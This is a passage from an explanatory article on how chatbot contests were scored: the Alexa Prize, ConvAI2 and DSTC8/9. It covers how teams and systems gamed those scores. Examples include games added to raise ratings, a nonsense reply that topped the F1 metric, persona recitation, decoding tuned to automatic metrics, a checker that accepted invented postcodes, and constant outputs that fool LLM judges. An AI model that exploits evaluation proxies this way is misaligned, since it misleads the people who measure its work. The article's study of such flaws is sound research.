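3. They tested both on 24,982 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair had drawn explicit praise from a user, such as "that's pretty cool", and the other came at random from the data.

When each ranker had 500,000 training examples, the one trained on ratings did slightly better, choosing the praised reply in 84.7% of pairs against 82.4% for the one trained on length. Training on length did not require ratings, so the team could also use unrated conversations, which roughly doubled the number available. With up to a million examples, the length ranker reached 87%.

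The test was also fairly easy, since a random reply will often be irrelevant. A hand-written ranker from the team's live system chose correctly only 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though that system reached the final. So a high score on this test may be a poor guide to how a ranker performs with users. Shalyminov and colleagues also found that conversation length correlated with both positive feedback (0.67) and negative feedback (0.49). Longer conversations offer more chances for both.

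### What teams did to raise their ratings

The clearest case of building for the score came in the first year, when several teams added games and quizzes, which significantly raised ratings and conversation length among some users. Amazon told the teams to remove them, because it said the games weren't really conversation and did nothing to advance research, and banned the tactic from then on. The average number of turns jumped twice in 2017, once at the end of the semifinals, when user ratings were about to decide two places in the final, and again in late September. In their report on the 2018 contest, Khatri and colleagues attribute both jumps to games that teams had added to get higher ratings and longer conversations.

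Some teams trained their systems directly on user ratings. Alana's ranker learned from them in 2017, and the University of Montreal's MILABot used them as the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices lead to higher rewards. In 2021 the Viola team fine-tuned one of its language models on conversations that users rated at least 4 stars or that lasted more than 20 turns. The team excluded very short conversations because many had high ratings for no obvious reason.

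Who led the conversation also mattered. Emory's 2017 bot, Emerson, tried four levels of initiative, from passive to active, and the team concluded that ratings were highest and conversations longest when the bot led. Stanford later designed Chirpy Cardinal to ask a question on every turn, which kept conversations moving but drew complaints such as "you ask too many questions". In follow-up experiments, the researchers found that users took more initiative when the bot made statements instead. Those experiments measured initiative, so they don't show how the change would have affected the bot's rating.

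Many teams wrote conversations in advance for popular subjects. Alquist, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, had a separate component for each topic, and other teams mapped out possible questions and replies about films or sport. In 2018 Amazon noticed that bots tended to steer users towards the subjects they handled well. When Amazon ran the 2018 winner again in 2020, films took up 37% of its exchanges, compared with 5 to 20% for the new finalists.

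This evidence is less direct than the evidence on games. Scripts did help ratings. When the Alana team removed parts of its bot one at a time, ratings fell most when it took out the rules based on ELIZA, whose methods had also won the first Loebner Prize. But scripts were also quick and predictable, so teams had reasons to use them besides ratings. Many teams also steered conversations by jumping quickly between unrelated topics, which Amazon found was associated with lower ratings.

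The Viola and Athena teams took special care with the opening of the conversation. Viola used prepared text for the first few turns, asking new users for their names and greeting returning users by name with a question about what had happened since they last spoke. Athena's introduction lasted about four exchanges. This work made sense because many users left almost at once, but neither team reported a trial that isolated the effect of these first exchanges on ratings.

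Amazon required bots to deflect requests for medical, financial and legal advice and to avoid offensive replies, so teams needed content filters to take part. They had some freedom in how to build them, and the Viola team replaced Amazon's default filter because it blocked harmless remarks such as "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart".

Stanford estimated that more than 10% of conversations with its bot contained profanity or openly offensive language from users. The team compared several ways of responding and found that changing the subject cut repeat offences by as much as 53%. It judged these responses by counting further offences instead of using star ratings, which measure the whole conversation.

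### Trials on live users, and the price of experiments

From 2018 Amazon gave teams a toolkit that could run A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a bot and the rest get another. Teams also received weekly reports on their conversations. By 2021 they could set aside part of their traffic for experiments that didn't count towards their ranking, and all nine teams did.

The Viola team's records show how ratings guided its decisions. The team tried a new model for choosing replies on its experimental traffic and moved it to its main traffic after ratings rose. The seven-day average there went from 3.25 to 3.30 within a week. It also rose from 3.36 to 3.40 when the team introduced a later version, trained on examples it had labelled itself.

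Changes this small are hard to interpret. The second change was a rise of 0.034 before rounding. With a standard deviation of 1.5, about 15,600 ratings would be needed in each week for that rise to equal two standard errors. The comparison was also between consecutive weeks, and faults took some of Viola's components offline during the period. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the results were not well controlled. They had an independent reason to prefer the second model, which chose a good reply 69% of the time on their own labelled data, compared with 58% for the untuned version.

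Teams were cautious about neural generation, in which a model composes the reply instead of filling in a template. In 2019–20, the teams behind Athena and another bot, DREAM, reported no benefit from it, but it was central to Chirpy Cardinal and to Gunrock, the bot from the University of California, Davis. Stanford's annotators found an error in 53% of the replies that Chirpy Cardinal generated this way, such as a question the user had already answered or a remark that made no sense. The Stanford team had chosen a fairly small model, a version of GPT-2, because its budget was limited and the bot had to reply quickly.

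Ratings were only one reason for caution, alongside cost, speed and reliability. Today's chatbots generate nearly all their replies with far more capable models. Amazon had started moving that way by 2023, when it gave teams access to a 20-billion-parameter language model.

The 2021 edition suggests that moving away from scripts could hurt a bot's performance while the models were still weak. The bots started well, but their performance levelled off early in the semifinals and then fell. Hu and colleagues attributed much of the decline to returning teams spending their time on new ideas. Alquist relied less on scripts that had worked well in earlier years, and Emora, the previous winner, tried a new way of representing the meaning of what users said. This explanation fits the lower scores from annotators, but users' rising expectations may also have contributed. If the explanation is right,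 several teams gave up some of their rating to do research, which a contest scored only by users would have discouraged.

### The case for real users

Most earlier research on open-domain chatbots relied on outside raters, whereas the Alexa Prize had unpaid users rate their own conversations. The 2019–20 edition alone produced more than 240,000 hours of conversation. Teams could see how their bots coped with background noise, abusive users and that week's news, which no fixed test set could have shown, and they could respond within days.

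There is also evidence that higher ratings reflected real improvement. Between the 2017 semifinals and the final, the finalists' average rating rose from 2.77 to 3.48. Annotators separately counted incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies, which made up 21 to 29% of all the bots' replies during the semifinals but only 11% of the finalists' replies in the week before the final. Part of that fall came from eliminating weaker bots, but the finalists improved as well. Their error rate probably would not have fallen if they had only learned to charm users.

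Users rated a bot on whether they wanted to talk to it again, and people can enjoy talking to a bot that gets facts wrong. When the Viola team labelled replies to train its ranker, it told annotators to assume that every reply was factually correct, because the ranker could not check. The team left accuracy to other parts of the system.

Amazon recognised that one rating was not enough, so Venkatesh and colleagues added measures of how often replies were wrong or irrelevant, how many subjects a bot could discuss and how long it stayed on each. They also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate conversations for engagement. These users gave an average of 2.4, compared with 3.0 from users in general.

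One way of combining the measures gave a bot a point for each measure on which it came within the margin of error of the two bots with the highest user ratings. Those two bots automatically earned every point, so the additional measures could never put another bot ahead of them. The researchers also tried a version that avoided this problem by comparing bots with the top two on each measure. In both cases, they justified the measures partly by their correlation with user ratings, which is a poor way to find out what user ratings miss.

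Outsiders could check little of this. The contest rules did not let teams publish conversations with real users, so the examples in the Athena and Viola papers come from students or from the researchers' own chats with their bots. Nobody outside could read five-star conversations and judge what had earned the rating. Stanford published its bot's code, and Amazon released Topical-Chat, a collection of more than 10,000 conversations on eight broad subjects. Those conversations are between people, so they don't help anyone check the ratings of bots.

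Amazon's own reports also support the complaint that the contest rewarded polish more than new methods. In 2017, features that improved the user's experience were relatively easy to build and could raise ratings substantially. Teams that put most of their effort into language understanding and dialogue management were not among users' favourites. Amazon responded by banning games, supplying common components so that teams could spend more time on research, and letting teams experiment without risk to their ranking. In 2023 it added a separate prize for science and innovation, so a team could win recognition for an idea that users did not yet like. Amazon's university competition has since become the Nova AI Challenge, which in its 2025 edition scored AI coding assistants on their resistance to attack and their usefulness.

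## ConvAI and ConvAI2: metric screening, then human conversations, 2017–2018

The Conversational Intelligence Challenge, or ConvAI, tried to give university and company teams human ratings without relying on the existing users of a voice assistant. It ran twice at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). In 2017, volunteers talked to the bots and rated them. The second edition, ConvAI2, attracted 23 teams in 2018. The organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would score for the prize. Hugging Face ranked first on every metric but second with the human raters, behind a team that had placed sixth in the screening.

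### Volunteers and Wikipedia paragraphs, 2017

Ten systems took part in the first contest, in which a bot and a person discussed a short passage from Wikipedia. The first round of rating lasted a week in July. According to Mila's *NIPS Conversational Intelligence Challenge Call for Human Evaluators* (2017), members of the competing teams would rate bots alongside the volunteers. After each conversation, the person scored its quality, breadth and engagement from 1 to 5.

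The organisers then released 2,778 conversations from this round so teams could study them before the final. The bot that won, bot#1337, had come second in this round with an average quality score of 2.31, behind the leader's 2.38. In *NIPS Conversational Intelligence Challenge 2017 Winner System*, Yusupov and Kuratov (2018) say the released conversations showed them how to improve the bot and helped them detect undesirable behaviour. They added the rule-based chatbot Alice for small talk, an opening remark about the passage's topic, and a component that summarised the passage. In the final, their bot scored 2.78.

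This was a simple form of ongoing human evaluation, with one batch of feedback between two rounds. The feedback clearly changed what the team built, but it is less clear that it decided the contest, because the final was small. The winner's average came from 68 conversations, the runner-up's 2.62 from 53, and the third-placed bot's 2.46 from only 13. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, the gap between the top two would have a standard error of 0.24, larger than the gap itself.

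People who took the bot's role scored 3.8, far above any bot. Many human participants found the encyclopedia passages dull, so the organisers chose a different task for the next year.

### The ConvAI2 procedure

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a small-talk contest whose data came from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. Each worker received a persona, a few sentences such as "I like to ski" and "I hate Mexican food", and had to play that person while getting to know their partner. Teams had 17,878 of these conversations for training and 1,000 as a development set.

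The original Persona-Chat test set was already public, so the organisers paid crowdworkers to write a new one, with 1,015 conversations and 100 new personas. Teams never saw the new set because they submitted their code and the organisers ran it.

1. From 21 April to 30 September 2018, each team could submit once a month. The organisers computed the automatic scores on the hidden test set and updated a public leaderboard.
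2. From 10 July, teams could also have volunteers talk to their systems through Facebook Messenger and Telegram.
3. The seven teams that ranked highest on the automatic metrics went on to the final human round.
4. In that round, crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each system and rated them.

The winner of the human round received $20,000 to spend on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the winner on the automatic metrics received $5,000 in cloud computing.

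The monthly limit allowed a team at most six submissions, so it could learn very little from its scores about the 6,634 replies in the hidden set. Hugging Face's results support this. Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) report in *TransferTransfo* that they tuned their settings on the development set, but two of their three scores were slightly better on the hidden set. ConvAI2 therefore had little trouble with overfitting to the test items, and its problems came from the metrics instead.

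### Perplexity, Hits@1 and F1

All three metrics used static evaluation. The system received a persona and the opening of a recorded conversation, and a program compared the system's output with what the human had said next.

**Perplexity** measures how well a system predicts the words of the recorded reply. If the reply has m words and the system gives the i-th word probability p(wᵢ), based on the conversation and the words before it, then

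perplexity = exp( −(1/m) · Σ log p(wᵢ) )

The formula printed in the competition paper lacks the exponential and the minus sign. Lower perplexity is better. Suppose a recorded reply has three words and the system gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, this is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words each time. Hugging Face scored 16.28, which Wolf and colleagues considered noticeably low for open conversation, though they thought the repetitive greetings in the data might partly explain it.

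Perplexity does not measure the replies a system generates. Two systems that assign the same probabilities to words get the same perplexity, even if they choose words differently and one gets stuck repeating a phrase. Perplexity also applies only to systems that assign probabilities to words, so a retrieval system, which picks a ready-made reply from a collection, has no perplexity.

**Hits@1/20** (Hits@1 for short) is a multiple-choice test. The system ranks the recorded reply against 19 replies taken at random from the data, and scores a hit if the recorded one comes first. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The metric suits retrieval systems, but it doesn't measure whether a system can write a reply, and the random alternatives are often easy to rule out because they are about a different topic.

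The organisers checked for shortcuts by adding the partner's last message to the list of candidate replies. People rarely repeat a message back, so a good system should hardly ever choose it. Most systems' scores fell, which suggests that they had relied on picking replies that shared words with the last message. Hugging Face's score fell the least. In another check, the organisers reworded the personas, so that "I am on a diet now" became "I need to lose weight". Hugging Face again did best, while one of the organisers' baselines did much worse than before. Hugging Face's lead on Hits@1 therefore did not depend only on matching words.

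**F1** measures how many words the system's reply shares with the recorded reply. Precision is the fraction of the system's words that appear in the recorded reply, and recall is the fraction of the recorded reply's words that appear in the system's. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the replies have a and b words and share c of them, F1 simplifies to 2c/(a + b). It works for any system that produces text, but it ignores word order and meaning.

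The dialogue history always came from two humans, so a system could contradict itself or repeat a question in live conversation without lowering its leaderboard score.

### A nonsense reply that beat every team

During the automatic round, the organisers found that a system could get the highest F1 in the contest by always replying "i am you to do and your is like", which they had made by stringing together several frequent words from the training data. This reply scored 19.6 on the hidden test set, where the best entry, from Hugging Face, scored 19.5.

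In one exchange from the Persona-Chat data, for example, one person asks, "Do you watch Game of Thrones?" and the other replies, "No, I do not have much time for TV." The constant reply and this recorded reply each have nine words and share two, "i" and "do". Precision and recall are both 2/9, so F1 is also 2/9, or 22.2 on the contest's scale of 0 to 100. A sensible answer such as "Never seen it. Is it any good?" shares no words with the recorded reply and scores zero.

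Almost everyone uses words like "i", "you" and "do", so a system that includes them in its replies will score a few points on nearly every item. A system that says something specific will usually score nothing for its most informative words.

The constant reply also scored 20.5 on the development set, so comparing its two scores would not have exposed it. No entry in the results appears to use this trick, and the organisers do not accuse any team of using it. But researchers went on using the metric. *You Impress Me* (2020) reported the best perplexity and F1 to date on the ConvAI2 task, while acknowledging that no automatic metric for open conversation is perfect. Researchers have since found constant outputs that fool LLM judges too.

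### One good placing was enough

The organisers ranked each team by its best position on any single metric. A team that came second on Hits@1 alone ranked above a team that came fourth on all three metrics. Teams also chose which metrics to enter. The organisers used the ParlAI software, whose submission page, *ConvAI2 Competition for NIPS 2018*, required a separate evaluation script for each metric.

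Only five of the 23 teams have a score on all three metrics, and ten have a score on just one. The seven places went to the seven teams that finished in the top three on at least one metric. Hugging Face came first on all three, and six other teams took the six second and third places. High Five and Little Baby qualified on Hits@1 alone.

The rule rewarded specialising, since a team could ignore two metrics without penalty, but that doesn't prove that teams specialised because of it. Dinan and colleagues said they let teams choose because a retrieval system cannot have a perplexity. The rule also had the advantage of letting retrieval systems and text generators into the same final when no automatic metric could compare them fairly.

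Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, qualified by coming third on F1, a metric on which a string of nonsense could score highly. It was eighth on Hits@1 and had no perplexity score. If the organisers had dropped F1 from the ranking, Lost in Conversation would have been eliminated. Averaging each team's positions over the metrics it entered would also have eliminated Lost in Conversation, in eighth place.

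Some evidence suggests that teams built towards the metrics. Hugging Face trained its model on two tasks at once. In one, the model predicted the next word, which trains it to minimise the logarithm of perplexity. In the other, it picked out the real next reply from among two to six random ones, a smaller version of Hits@1. Both tasks closely match the metrics, but language models learn by predicting words anyway, and Google's BERT model used a similar sentence-matching task at about the same time. Dinan and colleagues provide clearer evidence, reporting that entrants tried to optimise the automatic metrics directly. They could not say whether this helped or harmed the conversations, because nobody had people rate the same system with and without this optimisation.

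### The order changes

High Five chose not to take part in the human round, which left six teams. The organisers gave each crowdworker a persona and had them chat with a system for four to six turns. They then asked the crowdworker, "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" and used the answer, on a scale of 1 to 4, as the engagingness score. Crowdworkers also saw two personas and had to pick the one the system had been using. The organisers adjusted the engagingness scores for generous and harsh raters, but this did not change the ranking.

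| | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Engagingness | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 | 0.98 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 | 0.79 |
| Organisers' retrieval baseline | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 | 0.76 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 | 0.46 |
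| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.60 | 0.93 |
| Human | – | – | – | 3.48 | 0.96 |

Lost in Conversation beat Hugging Face by 0.43 points, a statistically significant difference. The lower half of the table is at least as strong evidence against screening by metrics. ADAPT Centre ranked second on F1 but last with the crowdworkers. In a sample conversation, its system produced the line "i love scuba diving yesterday." One of the organisers' own baselines, with a very poor F1, tied for third and was more engaging than three of the six finalists.

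The automatic metrics had some value, since Hugging Face came first on all of them and second in the human evaluation. Dinan and colleagues argue that an untrained model does badly on every metric, and that training a model to improve any one of them will also improve human ratings at first. But they consider the metrics weak at distinguishing systems of similar quality, which a contest has to do to rank its top entries. They also warn that six finalists are too few to measure the correlation between automatic and human scores.

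### Too many questions

To find out why Hugging Face had lost, the organisers took a random sample of the crowdworkers' conversations with the top two systems and had two annotators score them without knowing which system was in each. Both annotators preferred Lost in Conversation, by 2.78 to 2.47 and by 2.71 to 2.00. The crowdworkers had also preferred it in the same conversations, by 3.29 to 2.80. So the result did not depend on the crowdworkers' tastes alone, although both annotators came from the organisers' own team.

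The annotators commented that both systems were repetitive, inconsistent or boring at times. A common complaint about Hugging Face's system was that it asked too many questions. The organisers found that in its 100 conversations, the system began a reply with a word such as "what", "where" or "how" 107 times, whereas humans did so 12 times. At four to six turns per conversation, the system did this in roughly one reply in five. The count leaves out questions that open differently, such as "do you have any pets?", which the system asked twice in a single message.

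This would explain how a system could score best on every metric and still lose the contest. A question is often a good reply in a conversation between strangers, so a metric that scores one reply at a time is unlikely to penalise it. But a person who has just answered four questions in a row may not want another. Stanford's Alexa Prize team heard the same complaint about a bot designed to ask a question on every turn.

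Dinan and colleagues rightly call their conclusion tentative. They counted questions only after the annotators had complained about them, and one talkative outlier cannot show how engagingness changes with the number of questions. Both systems started from the same pretrained language model, OpenAI's GPT, but Lost in Conversation was also trained on Reddit comments and DailyDialog, another collection of conversations. That extra training could have improved its replies in ways that nobody counted. A proper test would take one system, change only how often it asks questions, and assign users to the versions at random.

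Several other explanations fit the data poorly. People wrote messages of the same average length to both systems, 11.9 words. Hugging Face repeated itself less within conversations, and 97% of its replies were unique across all its conversations, compared with 86% for Lost in Conversation. The crowdworkers were unlikely to notice the repetition across conversations, because each conversation was so short. Someone who talked to the winner every day might well have tired of hearing the same lines, but the human score did not capture this.

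### Why the volunteers' ratings did not count

The organisers had planned to use the volunteers' ratings as well. Volunteers on Messenger and Telegram were more like a chatbot's ordinary users than crowdworkers following instructions were, but many of their conversations were senseless, offensive or off task. In one, the human typed "Bye" repeatedly, with an occasional "Yo", and then rated the bot 5 out of 5, while a coherent conversation about dogs and hockey received a 4.

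The organisers discarded all the volunteers' ratings because they had no systematic way to separate the good conversations from the bad. This was reasonable, since if they had invented a filter after seeing the scores, their choice of filter could have decided the winner. But the prize then depended entirely on paid strangers' ratings of very short chats. Amazon also received odd ratings, such as one star for conversations that consisted only of a greeting, but it had enough traffic to average them out.

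Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, later showed how an organiser could filter raters by a rule fixed in advance:

1. Each crowdworker talks to six bots in random order and rates every conversation on several scales from 0 to 100.
2. One of the six is deliberately bad. It gives random replies with some of their words replaced by others.
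3. If a worker's ratings don't distinguish the bad bot from the other five at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers drop that worker.
4. They then rescale the remaining ratings to correct for generous and harsh workers.

They ran the whole procedure twice on ten systems. About 70% of the workers passed the check in the first run and 56% in the second. Overall scores from the two runs correlated at 0.969, so live ratings from strangers can be very repeatable. The method would have detected anyone who gave top marks to everything. It would be harder to use with volunteers, who have little reason to complete six conversations, including one with a broken bot.

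### Copying the persona

Persona detection was meant to show whether a system stayed in character, but the easiest way to score well was to recite the persona. A system that says "i like to ski" and "i hate mexican food" makes the right persona obvious, whatever its partner was talking about. Dinan and colleagues often saw systems repeat their persona almost word for word, and suggest that this could produce a high detection score and a low engagingness score. ADAPT Centre's system is consistent with this. Crowdworkers identified its persona 93% of the time, slightly more often than the winner's, but enjoyed talking to it least.

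The rules forbade copying from the persona, and Hugging Face's system filtered out replies that reused its wording. Even so, the system's designers faced a similar choice. The system ranked candidate replies by both how probable they were and how well they seemed to fit the conversation. Wolf and colleagues found that giving more weight to fit made replies more consistent with the persona but less varied.

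The organisers did not add persona detection to the engagingness score, so a system could not win the contest by reciting its persona. Personas may not help at all. Ji and colleagues tested five kinds of system with and without a persona, and people generally rated the versions without one at least as highly.

### Can screening remove the best system?

Ji and colleagues object to any contest that uses automatic scores to decide which entries people will rate. If the scores are a poor substitute for human judgement, the system people would have liked best may be eliminated before anyone talks to it. It is unknown whether this happened in ConvAI2, because the other sixteen teams never reached the final round. However, the winner came close to elimination and reached the final only because it placed third on one flawed metric.

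The organisers defended metric screening on the grounds that they could not arrange for people to assess every entry. Dinan and colleagues say it would have been very difficult to choose finalists without automatic metrics. At 100 conversations per system, rating all 23 teams would have taken 2,300 conversations instead of 700.

Ji and colleagues give DSTC6, held in 2017, as another example of screening. This appears to be a mistake, at least for its conversation track. Hori and Hori (2017), in *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6*, report human ratings for all 19 entries. The size of the released data is consistent with this, since *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) counts 40,000 rated replies, which is what 19 entries and a baseline would produce on the 2,000 test conversations.

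People rated every system in DSTC6, so its results can show what screening by automatic metrics would have done. Systems had to answer customers' tweets as a company's support staff would. Ten crowdworkers rated each reply from 1 to 5, and a program computed eight automatic metrics, including BLEU-4, which counts the runs of up to four words that a reply shares with human-written ones.

| Entry | What the team aimed for | BLEU-4 rank | Human rating | Human rank |
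|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, entry 3 | A mixture of varied replies and high BLEU | 15 | 3.54 | 1 |
| Team 3, entry 2 | Training on more varied data | 5 | 3.52 | 2 |
| MERL, entry 5 | High automatic scores, by combining systems | 2 | 3.43 | 14 |
| Microsoft, entry 2 | High BLEU | 19 | 3.31 | 18 |
| Team 6 | Not described | 1 | 2.99 | 19 |

If the organisers had sent only the top seven entries on BLEU-4 to the human raters, they would have eliminated the winner, which was also outside the top seven on each of the other seven metrics. The best remaining entry, from team 3, scored only 0.016 points lower, and Hori and Hori saw no big differences among the human ratings. A screen of this kind could easily have given first place to the wrong team while still finding a system that was practically as good.

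DSTC6 also contains some of the clearest cases of teams building for a metric. The Mitsubishi laboratory MERL, where both organisers worked, combined its systems using minimum Bayes risk decoding. Roughly, this method picks the candidate reply that should score best on the metric if the other candidates are treated as possible right answers. It gave MERL the highest scores on most of the automatic metrics, and MERL (2017) announced the best rank on objective metrics among the 19 submissions, but 13 entries had better human ratings. Microsoft tried to maximise BLEU, but its entry had the lowest BLEU-4 score of all.

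The Microsoft team suspected that the task itself favoured dull replies. *DSTC6 Task 2 MSR System Description* (2017) notes that companies in the data often asked customers to continue the conversation elsewhere, so a system could match many recorded replies by always asking for a private message.

Ji and colleagues' evidence against screening looks stronger. Across their ten systems, BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.883 with human ratings, so a screen based on it would have kept mostly the wrong ones. But people rated all six systems that retrieved human-written replies above all four that generated their own, and the correlation may largely reflect this divide. The result is a good reason not to screen the two kinds together on word overlap, but it is weaker evidence against screening a field of similar systems that way.

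Screening is probably safer when a program can check what matters most. In one track of DSTC9, systems answered users' questions from a collection of documents, and the organisers used automatic scores to choose 12 finalists for human rating. *Beyond Domain APIs* (2021) reports that entries better at finding the right passage also tended to get better human ratings, though people rated only the finalists.

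For small talk, ConvAI2 could have used a short round of human ratings as its screen. Rating 25 conversations for each of the 23 teams would have required 575 conversations. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, each team's average would have had a standard error of 0.2 points. That is too imprecise to separate Lost in Conversation from Hugging Face, but easily precise enough to separate either of them from ADAPT Centre. The organisers of the interactive track at DSTC9 went further and paid for human ratings while teams were still building their systems.

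## Simulated users as the test: DSTC8 and DSTC9, 2019–2021

ConvAI2's automatic screening scored only single replies. For systems that carry out a task, organisers can screen entries with whole conversations, because they can decide in advance what a customer wants and write a program, called a user simulator, that asks for it. In 2019 the eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC8) gave every team a user simulator, screened the entries with it, and then had crowdworkers talk to systems from 11 teams. The system that did best with the simulator completed 89% of its tasks there but only 66% with people, and a different team won.

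### An information desk for tourists

Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) describe the contest in *Results of the Multi-Domain Task-Completion Dialog Challenge*. Each team built a dialogue system that used a database to answer tourists' questions and make bookings. The system covered seven subjects, including hotels, restaurants and trains, and a single conversation could involve several. Teams trained their systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations between people. They worked in ConvLab, an open-source platform that Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2019) designed to let researchers combine ready-made components and test the whole system.

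The organisers wanted to score whole systems because, as *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) explains, a better component does not necessarily make a better system. The early state tracking contests had left open whether a better tracker would improve the whole system. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, tested this by putting different trackers into otherwise identical ConvLab systems. On recorded turns, COMER was the most accurate (48.8%), followed by TRADE (48.6%) and SUMBT (46.7%). With simulated users, the order reversed. The system with SUMBT completed 27.8% of its tasks, the one with TRADE 22.4% and the one with COMER 17.3%. Takanobu and colleagues suspect that errors in the data's labels distorted the accuracy scores on recorded turns.

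### How the simulator worked

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced this kind of simulator in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), as a way to train a dialogue system without recorded conversations. It works as follows:

1. The simulator receives a goal, which lists the user's constraints, the facts to ask for and the bookings to make.
2. It turns the goal into a stack of planned statements and questions, called the agenda.
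3. After each system reply, a language-understanding model works out what the system said. Hand-written rules then update the agenda, for example by putting the answer to the system's question on top.
4. The simulator takes one or more items off the top, and a template turns them into English.

The DSTC8 organisers drew 500 goals at random, based on how often each kind of request occurred in MultiWOZ, and used the same 500 for every entry.

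Takanobu and colleagues print two conversations with a simulator of this type. Its goal included a table for eight at a moderately priced British restaurant in the centre, a hotel with parking, and the hotel's postcode. The first system booked a restaurant called the Copper Kettle, found a hotel, gave the postcode and booked the rooms. The second booked the same restaurant, but when the simulator asked for a moderately priced hotel with parking, the system failed to record the price and replied with a reference number. The simulator asked for the postcode, and the system thanked it for using the service. The simulator replied, "That sounds fine, I just need the postcode though," and asked again after the system said another farewell. A person would probably have complained or explained the request differently.

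In DSTC8 a conversation succeeded only if the system supplied every requested item and every booking met all the constraints. A system that made both bookings but left out the postcode failed. But the scoring program checked only that each requested item was present and in a plausible format, so an invented postcode could pass.

### What teams built with the simulator in hand

Each team could submit five entries, but it could run the simulator on its own computers for as many practice conversations as it liked. Teams could also generate new goals, so they were unlikely to overfit to the 500 in the test. The greater risk was overfitting to the simulator's limited vocabulary and predictable behaviour, which were the same for every goal.

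Most teams improved the organisers' rule-based baseline piece by piece. Team 1 used a stronger language-understanding model based on BERT, added rules for requests that mixed several subjects, and wrote templates that answered several points at once to shorten the conversation. Team 2 had its system confirm details that it often misclassified. Team 4 wrote more elaborate rules for choosing the next action. Li and colleagues saw little advantage in replacing rules with learned models except in language understanding.

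Rules suited a simulator that followed rules, and teams could find and patch each failure. But teams also had a rule-based baseline to start from, and none is on record saying it chose rules to suit the simulator. Team 5 instead fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to handle the whole task.

### Two rankings of the same teams

The organisers received 38 submissions from 12 teams and sent 25 to human evaluation: every entry with a simulated success rate above 50%, and each team's best entry even if it fell short, unless it had a serious fault. Crowdworkers held at least 100 conversations with each system. In each conversation they had a goal, and they judged whether the system had met it. The final ranking used only their judgements.

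| Team | How it chose its next action | Success with simulator | Success with people | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules | 88.80% | 65.81% | 2 |
| 2 | Rules | 88.60% | 65.09% | 3 |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | 82.20% | 64.10% | 4 |
| 4 | Rules | 80.60% | 62.91% | 5 |
| 5 | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 79.40% | 68.32% | 1 |
| 6 | Neural network | 58.00% | 43.56% | 7 |
| 7 | Reinforcement learning | 56.60% | 25.77% | 9 |
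| 8 | Reinforcement learning | 55.20% | 23.30% | 10 |
| 9 | Reinforcement learning | 54.00% | 18.81% | 11 |
| 10 | Reinforcement learning | 52.20% | 54.90% | 6 |
| 11 | Not described | 34.80% | 36.45% | 8 |
| Baseline | Rules | 63.40% | 56.45% | – |

Each figure is for the team's best entry on that test. The leaderboards on ConvLab's *DSTC8 Track 1* page show that teams 2, 4, 5 and 8 had different best entries with the simulator and with people. Team 5's winning entry therefore scored at most 79.40% with the simulator and fell by at most 11 points with people. Team 1 had the same best entry on both tests, and its score fell by 23 points.

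Team 5's lead in success rate could easily be luck. With 100 conversations per system, the 2.5-point difference between the top two has a standard error of about 6.6 points, and four times as many conversations would only halve that error. The crowdworkers' other ratings are better evidence for Team 5's first place. Crowdworkers gave it 4.15 out of 5 for understanding and 4.29 for appropriate replies, while no other team scored above 3.78 for understanding or 3.84 for appropriate replies.

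The same five teams lead both rankings, and the rank correlation across all 11 teams is 0.74. This agreement comes entirely from the split between the top five and the bottom six, because the rank correlation is exactly zero within the top five and −0.09 within the bottom six. The simulator separated good systems from poor ones but gave no useful information about the order within either group.

That made it a reasonable filter, provided the threshold was generous. Team 11 got through only because of the exception for best entries, and then beat three teams that had passed the threshold. The organisers would have eliminated the winner if they had sent only the top four teams to the crowdworkers. A final ranking based on the simulator would have put Team 1 first and greatly exaggerated its progress, since it beat the baseline by 25 points with the simulator but by only 9 with people. The gains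 of Teams 2, 3 and 4 with people were also just 34 to 41% of their gains with the simulator, though these proportions are rough because the human samples were small.

Teams 7, 8 and 9 lost more than half their success rate when their systems were tested with people instead of the simulator. All three used reinforcement learning, and if they trained on ConvLab's simulator, their systems may have learned habits that worked only there. But Li and colleagues don't say what the teams trained against. Two other teams that used reinforcement learning did much better with people, and Team 10 even improved slightly, with a combination of two published models, SUMBT and LaRL. When Takanobu and colleagues tested their own version of that combination, its success rate fell from 40.4% with the simulator to 14% with people, so the method alone evidently doesn't determine the size of the gap between simulator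 and human results.

### DSTC9 checks the answers

The crowdworkers in DSTC8 could not see the database, so they could not tell whether a phone number was real. The organisers added a check in the next edition, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9*. A worker who marked a conversation as successful now also had to enter the facts the system had supplied, and the organisers looked them up in the database. The final ranking used the average of two success rates, one based on the worker's verdict alone and one that also required the facts to match. The top seven teams had 500 human conversations each, and the other three had 200 to 250. The organisers also added a database check to the simulated test and doubled its size to 1,000 conversations.

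The table shows six of the ten teams, which DSTC9 numbered afresh.

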